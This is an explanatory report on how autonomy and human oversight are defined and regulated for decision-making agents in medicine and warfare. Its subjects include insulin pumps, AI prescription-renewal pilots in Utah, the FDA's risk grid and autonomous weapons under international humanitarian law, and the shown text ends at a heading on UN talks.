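# Safety and control of autonomous agents that make their own decisions in healthcare and defence

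## What it means for a system to act without case-by-case approval

Autonomous agents in healthcare and defence choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, and some of those actions can injure or kill. Older agents are controllers that follow fixed rules, while newer ones run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Doctors, engineers, military officers and lawyers have worked on keeping such systems safe for decades, mostly without reading each other's work, and their methods have more in common than their terminology.

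An automated insulin delivery system, worn by people with diabetes, connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a small pump. About every five minutes, the sensor sends a reading, a controller predicts the wearer's glucose level, and the pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. This amounts to nearly 300 dosing decisions a day, many made while the wearer is asleep. No one approves each dose individually because approval was given in advance, when a regulator allowed the device onto the market, a clinician prescribed it and chose the patient's settings, and the patient switched it on.

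The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on its ships, works on the same principle. In its automatic mode, the radar searches for fast objects closing on the ship, a computer works out from speed and course whether an object is a threat, and the gun fires. A missile skimming the waves can cover the last three kilometres in about ten seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to consider and answer a request to fire. The captain instead decides whether to have the automatic mode on, given the ship's location and the traffic nearby.

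In both cases a person approved a class of decisions in advance, and the machine then makes the individual ones. Under case-by-case approval, a person must agree to each decision before it takes effect. Advance approval still requires human judgement, but people judge how the system behaves rather than each decision it makes. A clinician who signs off a single dose can consider the particular patient and amount, whereas one who prescribes the pump accepts thousands of doses that nobody has calculated yet, based on evidence about how the controller behaves.

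### Agents, loops and envelopes

An agent here means any system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It need not be clever. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer, which plays chess on its own without being self-aware. A machine's complexity is separate from its freedom to act, and an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, also makes this distinction. Software that reads a scan and drafts a report for a radiologist to sign is far more complex than an insulin controller but has much less freedom to act.

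People usually describe that freedom by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. Being on the loop is weaker protection than it may sound. *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, a Popular Science account of work by the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, describes weapons that have to fire faster than a human can react, so the supervisor can only stop further firing. That may prevent a second mistake, but probably not the first. Similarly, a sleeping pump wearer can intervene only if an alarm wakes them.

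DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea of the loop suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. This is partly right, because a modern targeting network contains many loops, and a person in one may be unable to see the others. But the terms are still useful for describing a single decision, and most of the confusion comes from applying them to an entire machine or organisation.

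An agent's operating envelope is the set of stated conditions under which it may act alone. For the pump, these are a specific patient, a working sensor and a maximum dose, and for the gun, they are certain speeds and directions of approach. A fallback is the person, or the simpler action or controller, that takes over when the agent leaves its envelope or fails. If the sensor signal drops out, a typical pump returns to a steady background rate that the clinician set beforehand.

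A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. For a train, standing still usually qualifies. Neither of the two machines above has anything so convenient. Pausing insulin protects a patient whose glucose is low, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none for many hours can become dangerously ill. A silent gun is safe for a passing airliner and not for the crew, if a missile is on its way. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy better known as Directive 3000.09, concedes as much in its glossary: minimising failure there means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and a weapon that never engaged anything would not meet the standard. (An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend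 to attack.)

### Autonomy belongs to a function

Whether a machine is autonomous often depends on which of its functions is meant. Automated insulin systems adjust the background flow of insulin by themselves, but most still rely on the wearer to announce a meal and confirm the dose for it. The same device therefore has an autonomous function and a supervised one. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), likewise treats mobility, targeting, intelligence and several other functions separately.

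Weapons often control their own movement while a person chooses the targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio link, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact without a command, but operators still selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones would therefore count as autonomous if judged only by how they flew, but not if judged only by how their targets were selected.

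Control of a single function can also shift between human and machine. Scharre (2023) points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that the Aegis system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air defence system each have several modes with different amounts of autonomy. Users may also allow a machine less autonomy than it is capable of. The Altius, a drone built by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself under supervision, but an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The procedure therefore keeps a human in the loop, although the hardware would support having one on the loop. A safety argument that relies on such a procedure depends on the user's willingness to follow it even when the radio link fails or the targets come too fast.

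### The Pentagon's three categories

The US Defense Department classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Homing missiles are the standard example. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, arguably fits this definition because it detects enemy radar emitters and flies into them without an operator choosing the particular radar. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets operators stop an engagement before the damage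 becomes unacceptable. The ship's gun is an example when it runs in automatic mode while a crew member watches the display.

These categories roughly correspond to having a human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for operator-supervised weapons, and out of the loop for the rest. The loop terms obscure the fact that the Department counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons, which causes trouble in public debate. By the Department's own definitions, the United States has fielded autonomous weapons for decades. US policy also does not require a human in the loop, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists the belief that it does as a myth. The Department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what counts as appropriate depends on the context.

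A homing missile falls in the most restrained category because the operator makes the decision that counts before launch. A pilot identifies a particular ship and fires at it, and the missile uses its autonomy to reach that ship. Nobody steers the missile after launch, and with the type that locks on in flight, the seeker finds the target only once the missile is well on its way. But the pilot approved a specific engagement rather than a class of engagements, so this is still case-by-case approval, with a delay between the approval and the effect.

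How a missile that locks on after launch is classified depends on how the crew uses it as well as on its hardware. The seeker scans a patch of sea or ground, which the Department of Defense calls the acquisition basket, and homes in on what it finds there. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the basket holds only the targets the operator chose. If a crew instead fired it at a stretch of water where they only suspected there were enemy ships, it would be hard to distinguish from Harpy.

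It also matters how broad a target group can be before it no longer counts as selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, while a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the definition does not settle whether the commander selected those targets, and the commander's responsibility for an unlawful strike may depend on the answer.

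Observers also disagree about which weapons are already autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, a drone that loiters over an area before attacking, as able to find, select and strike targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that the V2U comes closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Those two statements can't both be right if they use "autonomous" in the same sense. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends mostly on its software settings and the orders for its use, which outsiders rarely see.

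On June 5, 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

### What language models add

Nobody wrote those definitions with language models in mind. A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that treats some of its output as commands, for example to look up a record, send a message or place an order. The program carries out each command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces the next command, until the task is done.

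The inputs to such an agent are open-ended. An insulin controller receives numbers, whereas an agent that renews prescriptions may receive a message from a patient who says that the tablets make her dizzy, she has started a herbal remedy and she will be abroad in March. The reason for using a language model is that it can handle such messages, but they vary so much that nobody can list in advance everything the agent will have to handle.

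The more tools a system has, the more ways it can go wrong. A pump controller can only change the flow of insulin. An agent with access to medical records, pharmacy orders and email can combine them in sequences its developers never tried, and a sequence may be harmful even if each step is permitted.

Testing is also harder when engineers cannot list a system's behaviour in advance. The Defense Department's testing rules refer to a weapon's "operating states" and provide for extra tests of each new one, which works if engineers can list the states. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are around 10<sup>94</sup> possible messages twenty fragments long. The possible histories of glucose readings are also too numerous to test, but because the readings are numbers on a scale, a controller can respond to 141 almost exactly as it does to 140, and an engineer can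 show that no reading produces more than the maximum dose. Two sentences that differ by one word can lead a language model to opposite actions, so a test of one is weaker evidence of how the model will respond to the other.

Military planning raises a different difficulty because the agent may not be a weapon. Just Security cites the company Scale AI's notion of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action, and finds it unclear where this falls in the Pentagon's categories. CSIS proposes redefining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands munitions. This follows the logic of the existing definition, which depends on who chooses the target rather than on the chooser's physical form. CSIS would also include any military agent whose actions can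 lead to a kill, which, read literally, would cover much logistics software.

### Patients and opponents

The mechanisms described so far apply surprisingly well to both medicine and war, but the purposes differ. A medical agent is supposed to benefit the person it acts on, who has usually consented to it and will suffer if it goes wrong. A weapon is supposed to do harm, and its worst errors fall on people who never consented to it and may not know it exists.

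Medical systems also rarely face an adversary. Diabetes can be erratic, but an insulin pump that performed well in a trial will probably perform about as well next year in similar patients. However, someone could tamper with a pump's wireless link, and a person seeking opioids has reason to learn which answers lead a prescribing agent to approve them. Weapons routinely face adversaries. The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure, and it requires that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Because the other side learns from each use, a weapon's test results become less reliable over time in a way that clinical trial results do not.

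The difference also affects fallbacks. When an insulin controller returns to its background rate, the people who take over share the goal it was built for. If a weapon stops and waits for its operator whenever the signals look wrong, an opponent who learns this will try to make them look wrong.

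## Medical decisions that a machine may not make alone

Whether a machine may make a medical decision alone depends only partly on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Regulators allow an insulin pump to choose doses that could kill its wearer, but California does not allow an insurer's software to refuse on its own to pay for a knee scan. Legislators, regulators and doctors also consider whether anyone can undo the decision, whether anyone can check it before it does damage, and who is responsible for the result. They rarely set out these criteria together, and the criteria can conflict.

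An irritating skin cream does little lasting damage because the patient can stop using it, but stopping a drug cannot undo a brain bleed it has already caused. Between these extremes, reversing the harm depends on someone noticing it. A patient with a ninety-day prescription has plenty of time to stop taking the drug but may not know to, because rising blood pressure or a failing kidney often causes no symptoms.

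Whether anyone can check a decision depends on who sees it. A cardiologist who receives a risk score can look at the cholesterol and blood pressure readings behind it, while most patients can only trust it or ignore it. US law already uses this distinction when it exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that one condition concerns whether the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Expertise does not always help, though. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Hall Render, mentions software that processes signals or laboratory samples, whose users may be unable to tell whether a result is right.

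A check must also come in time. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), an opinion piece on the health news site STAT, compares the person on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

Accountability in medicine works largely through licences. A state board can discipline a doctor who prescribes carelessly, and the patient can sue. Software has no licence, so someone has to decide whether its maker, the hospital or the doctor whose name is on the prescription is accountable for its prescribing errors.

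### The FDA's two-axis grid

In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper that outlines a way to combine some of these considerations. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices built on models that generate text or images. The paper does not set policy. The FDA took comments on it until 19 October and has not committed to the approach.

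The grid's horizontal axis shows how independently the software acts, and its vertical axis shows how bad the consequences are, from limited to severe, if someone relies on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing a person towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. Risk rises along both axes, and the FDA suggests that it could expect more evidence from a manufacturer as the risk rises.

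Software that only gives information can still rank high on the grid. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports the FDA's examples. Advice to treat a poison ivy rash with hydrocortisone ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department and advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose both rank high.

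In two of the examples, software acts with full autonomy. One system prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, and the other starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a patient with a stroke. Innolitics places the antibiotic system lower. A throat swab has already confirmed the diagnosis, so the software only has to choose a standard treatment. The main danger is an allergy, which the patient's record or a simple question will usually reveal, and a patient who reacts mildly can stop taking the tablets.

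Most strokes come from a clot that blocks an artery in the brain, and the stroke drug can reopen it. Others come from bleeding, which the drug makes worse, so staff must first rule out a bleed with a brain scan. Even among the carefully selected patients in the 1995 trial that established the treatment, about 6 per cent of those who received the drug had a symptomatic brain bleed, compared with under 1 per cent on placebo. Doctors have limited means of stopping such a bleed once it starts.

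Lenz reads the grid as a version of the standard method for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. More autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient. But oversight helps only to the extent that the overseer would catch the error, and this reasoning leaves out how often the software errs. A very reliable autonomous system could do less harm than an unreliable one with a distracted supervisor.

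Software's position on the grid can also change during use. A conversation may start with general facts about chest pain and end with an instruction to stay at home. The FDA would judge how directive the conversation is by its substance, and Hall Render notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. The agency is also considering whether a tool carries more risk when it is used by patients, or by generalists working outside their specialty, than when it is used by a specialist.

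The grid ranks decisions, but no square is off limits. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises manufacturers, points out that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each region would bring or how the grid relates to the existing classes of medical device. The grid therefore does not determine which decisions a machine may make.

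A more basic limitation is that the grid has no axis for the harm caused by delay. A stroke patient loses brain tissue every minute that the artery stays blocked, so waiting for a signature does harm even when the decision is correct. An implanted defibrillator, a fixed-rule device outside the scope of the FDA's paper, monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a lethal rhythm. Nobody reviews these life-or-death decisions beforehand. Doctors accept this because a person whose heart has stopped pumping loses up to a tenth of their chance of survival with each minute, and because an unnecessary shock, though painful and occasionally dangerous, is usually survivable.

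### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Some US states have gone further than ranking risks and reserved certain decisions for people. Health insurers there often review a proposed treatment before agreeing to pay for it, and a refusal can delay or end the treatment. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that judgement, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025, according to the law firm Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

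The prohibition is aimed at refusals because a wrongful refusal by software harms a patient who had no say in its use, whereas a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. However, one sentence of California's statute reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which, read literally, includes approvals. Elsewhere the statute lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests. The word "delay" is also hard to apply, because a program that sorts requests into fast and slow queues arguably delays everything in the slow one. Insurers cannot use human review as an excuse for slowness, since the statute still requires them to decide within five business days, or within 72 hours when the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger.

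Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

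These distinctions depend little on how severe a client's problem is. The ban covers even a reassuring message to a mildly anxious client, because the definition of therapeutic communication includes offering empathy in response to distress. The act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. Much may therefore depend on how a company describes its product. A chatbot sold as a therapist is plainly unlawful, but the law is less clear about a general-purpose chatbot in which people confide the same troubles.

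Under U.S. federal law, a prescription must come from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a bill before Congress also known as H.R. 238, would let AI count as such a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the particular drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the software. A state could therefore allow AI to prescribe blood pressure tablets but not opioids, or could choose not to let it prescribe any drugs.

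Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest action. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it passed, Utah's trials of automated prescribing might not qualify, because they rest on officials' temporary promise not to enforce licensing rules rather than on a statute that names AI as a prescriber.

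### What Utah keeps out of its trials

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 with the power to make such promises. The best documented example is the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025 and made public in January 2026. Doctronic's language-model agent interviews a patient and can then send a renewal directly to the pharmacy, although physicians first checked each of the early cases. The agent may renew only existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, and the patient must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

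Press accounts describe wider exclusions than the drug list attached to the agreement supports. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the trial leaves out painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention-deficit disorder, and Medical Economics (2026) added drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring. But the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers, so the reported exclusion of painkillers is accurate only if it refers to opioids. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test, and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's public page on the trial, nevertheless states that the AI will not handle addictive substances.

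Officials may have shortened the list since, as the agreement allows. It is more reassuring that the list omits lithium, methotrexate, digoxin and insulin, all of which can do serious harm at doses not far above the effective dose.

A second trial, with the company Legion, covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The Utah Department of Commerce bars the software from issuing new prescriptions, changing doses or renewing controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics. The software must hand the patient over to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

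The exclusion of new prescriptions lasted only until October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Utah has allowed software from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Acne is a cautious place to begin because it is visible and a delay or a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm. But isotretinoin, which doctors prescribe for severe acne, causes serious birth defects, so a sensible limit has to name the permitted drugs as well as the diagnosis.

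### The objections of medical bodies

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, uses the term "augmented intelligence" because it believes software should assist doctors, not replace them. Its November 2023 principles call for a person to intervene at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences. The greater the potential harm, the earlier a physician should exercise judgement. In its April 2024 guidance, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, holds physicians accountable for how they use AI and expects them to be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice.

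The federation's principle makes sense when a doctor has seen the advice, but it is difficult to apply when the software sends a renewal directly to the pharmacy. Under the agreement with Doctronic, a clinician can be the named prescriber without ever dealing with the patient, and the state agrees not to discipline that clinician for relying on the software. Patients can still sue the company, but nobody's licence is at stake, which removes one of the usual incentives to be careful. Instead, the Utah office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which would withdraw the company's permission for all renewals at once.

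In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the trial only after the system was live, and recommended immediate suspension. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) cited the legislature's mandate to waive rules temporarily so that the state can test AI under controlled conditions.

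The board's claim about each refill is too strong as a description of ordinary practice. Doctors often write a prescription with several refills, and the pharmacist dispenses them without any new medical assessment. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites an AMA article on how doctors can save two hours a day by writing prescriptions that last a year. A doctor who does so approves a year of doses in advance, with no questions in between. Doctronic's software at least asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses at every refill.

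The board's case is stronger once a prescription has run out, because someone is supposed to review the treatment at that point. For example, Utah's list includes flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. A large trial in the late 1980s found that it raised the death rate among people who had had a heart attack, so a patient who has a heart attack between renewals needs a doctor to reconsider the drug. The software asks about new medical events and would probably catch the heart attack if the patient mentioned it, but a doctor with the hospital's discharge letter would not have to rely on the patient's account.

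Professional interest may influence these objections, because doctors gain when the law reserves work for them. The California Senate office behind SB 1120 names the California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, as the bill's sponsor. This is a reason to examine doctors' arguments closely, but the flecainide case is still real.

### Access to care and the harm of waiting

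The case for letting machines make medical decisions starts with a shortage of clinicians. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and rural areas typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental healthcare. Supporters argue that if software handled routine prescription renewals, doctors would have more time for difficult cases and fewer people would run out of medicine.

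A shortage makes competent software more valuable, but it does not show that any particular software is competent. Doctronic points to its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans agreed with the clinicians' in 99.2 per cent of cases. However, the study covered new complaints, and an agent that renews prescriptions needs to notice when a long-standing treatment has become unsafe. Doctronic also cites estimates that patients' failure to take their medicines costs the United States $100 billion to $300 billion a year. Faster renewals could recover only part of that sum, because people stop taking medicines over price, side effects and forgetfulness as well as expired prescriptions.

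Longer prescriptions would also relieve some of the burden without any AI, but they do not help a patient whose prescription has already expired and whose doctor has no appointment for six weeks. For that patient, the realistic alternative to the software may be no medicine at all, so a comparison with a careful physician who has time to spare is irrelevant.

Apixaban, another drug on Utah's list, prevents clots in people with an irregular heartbeat. Renewing it by mistake could cause serious bleeding in someone whose health has changed, but its protection wears off within a day or two of the last tablet, and a lapse can lead to a stroke. Refusing renewal when in doubt is therefore no safer as a general rule than granting it, so someone has to resolve the doubt quickly.

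Doctronic's agreement partly provides for this by sending clinical doubts to a physician licensed in Utah. But if the software cannot match the patient's name to the prescription or read the details on the label, it shows the patient a message that it cannot help, with an email address for technical support. The machine's decision not to act would be a nuisance for someone who takes vitamin D, but it could endanger someone who takes the blood thinner apixaban.

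The FDA counts both missed emergencies and needless escalation as harms, because software that sends every caller to hospital causes anxiety and unnecessary care, and patients eventually stop trusting its advice.

The Illinois ban on detecting mental states has a similar drawback. It would apparently outlaw a program that listened to a therapy session and alerted the therapist to signs of suicidal despair, even though the therapist would decide what to do. Utah requires the software in its psychiatric trial to watch for those signs and refer the patient to a person. The Illinois ban protects clients from software that misreads them, but it also prevents warnings about signs that a tired therapist might miss.

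## Military decisions that a machine may not make alone

No treaty on the conduct of war reserves particular decisions for people in the way that California's statute reserves refusals of care for clinicians. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on how armies may attack, places several duties on the people "who plan or decide upon an attack". From this, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Conventions, infers that commanders may leave technical tasks to a machine but must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful, and must answer for that judgement. Few governments dispute this, but they disagree about how far ahead, and in how much detail, the commander has to judge.

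Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore treats each strike as an attack that began when the weapon was activated. The person activating it has to foresee every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and be satisfied that all of them would be lawful. This is more demanding than prescribing an insulin pump, where the doctor at least knows who will receive the insulin.

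### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature. Other objects, such as a hotel that houses troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, become military objectives through their use, location or purpose. They must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying them must offer a definite advantage at the time. A lorry that takes soldiers to the front in the morning and carries families away from it in the afternoon is a lawful target only in the morning. A weapon that compares shapes and heat signatures with a stored profile may recognise the lorry both times, but the profile contains no information about who is on board.

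People are harder to classify than lorries because their legal protection can change. Civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or wounds leave them defenceless. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a base. A thief who wants to sell them remains protected, while one who is helping the enemy does not, and the two could look identical to a sensor. There is also no agreed signal for surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, but the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so a machine would also have to detect when its classification is uncertain.

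Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A machine would need to estimate both and have some way of comparing them. Software can already help estimate the harm by predicting how many people in a building a particular bomb would kill. The military advantage, however, depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a radar might open the way for an air raid that night, or it might achieve almost nothing because the commander has just called the raid off.

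There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A programmer could avoid the comparison by forbidding any strike that would probably kill a civilian, which would protect civilians better than the law does. Any higher limit requires someone to decide how many civilian deaths a target is worth before knowing what the target is.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A machine would have to judge whether there is time to check the target again, and notice evidence against continuing the attack. A ship's crew may be able to stop a supervised gun that picks the wrong target, but nobody can pass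 new information to a drone that has lost its radio link. Civilians then depend on the limits that the drone's users set before launch and on whatever it can detect.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants states to adopt a treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricts all others.

One prohibition proposed by the ICRC would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as systems that keep learning after launch and swarms whose members react to each other in ways that nobody programmed. The ICRC argues that using such a weapon means attacking without knowing what it will hit.

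The requirement to explain a machine's decisions is open to question. Gunners cannot tell where a particular shell will land, only how widely shells scatter, and doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully knowing how it works. If tests showed that a neural network mistook buses for tanks once in a million sightings, a commander could predict its effects without being able to explain any single mistake. But that figure would hold only in conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones. An explanation is useful mainly because it helps a commander foresee when the test results will no longer apply.

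The other prohibition would cover weapons aimed at people, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes outlawing weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which are crude autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and armed groups would acquire them.

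This ban would not protect a tank's crew, although a weapon that destroys the tank will probably kill them too. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to prevent mistakes, because a working enemy tank is a lawful target at any time. It makes less sense if the ban is there because it is wrong for a machine to choose people to kill.

For the weapons that remain, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature. It would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon may operate, keep it away from civilians, and require a supervisor who can intervene and switch it off. Armies already observe most of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching. The proposal would therefore restrict armies little today, but it would restrict them more in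 future because it would bar autonomous weapons from any town where civilians remain, even when the target is a tank.

### Responsibility, dignity and error

Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on how often the weapons make mistakes. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, argue that autonomous weapons undermine accountability, because it makes no sense to hold a machine responsible and the people around it gain a "moral buffer" between themselves and the killing. Defenders reply that the person who activated the weapon is responsible. The ICRC itself insists that a human always makes the decision to attack.

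The gap is real but narrower than critics often suggest. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who used an approved autonomous weapon carefully and in good faith would probably have committed no crime if it hit an ambulance. The same is true if an officer's guided missile malfunctions. Autonomy adds cases in which the weapon worked as designed but nobody chose to hit the ambulance. The officer's state would usually still be responsible under international law, much as a patient in Utah can sue the company when no doctor's licence is at stake. But suing a state for its conduct in war is far harder.

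The argument from dignity concerns the victim. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calls autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who objects that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to data and sensor readings. On this view, people are owed a decision by someone who understands what killing them means and might refuse.

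Artillery is a problem for the argument that killing people without considering them as individuals violates their dignity. A gunner who shells a map reference hasn't considered the individuals there either, and few people think this makes every barrage an affront to dignity beyond the ordinary horror of war. If a machine killed fewer bystanders, the people it spared might also find the argument unconvincing. The point that a human can decline to fire is harder to dismiss. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire when the law would let them shoot, and a weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile removes that chance, however good its sensors are.

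Whether machines would make fewer mistakes depends heavily on the setting. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos concludes that software should inform such decisions but not make them, because a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

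His story shows how a responsible officer behaves after an error, but it is weak evidence that a machine would have done worse, since an experienced leader with good information also got it wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated target selection can make strikes more accurate and less risky for civilians. People get tired and frightened, and Zampaglione and colleagues note that strain slows drone pilots' reactions and causes errors. Neither side has evidence comparable to a clinical trial. To settle the matter, an army would have to compare people and machines on the same ambiguous scenes, with an opponent trying to fool both.

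The need for speed is a convincing argument for autonomy in the ship's gun, whose crew has about ten seconds. It is much less convincing for a drone that circles for an hour looking for a truck, because any hurry there usually comes from a lost radio link or a shortage of operators. Governments also cite deterrence, and US officials have said they may be compelled to build these weapons if their competitors do. This is a reason to study and perhaps stock a weapon, but it doesn't make the weapon better at recognising surrender, and rivals can use the same reasoning about the United States.

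### The UN talks

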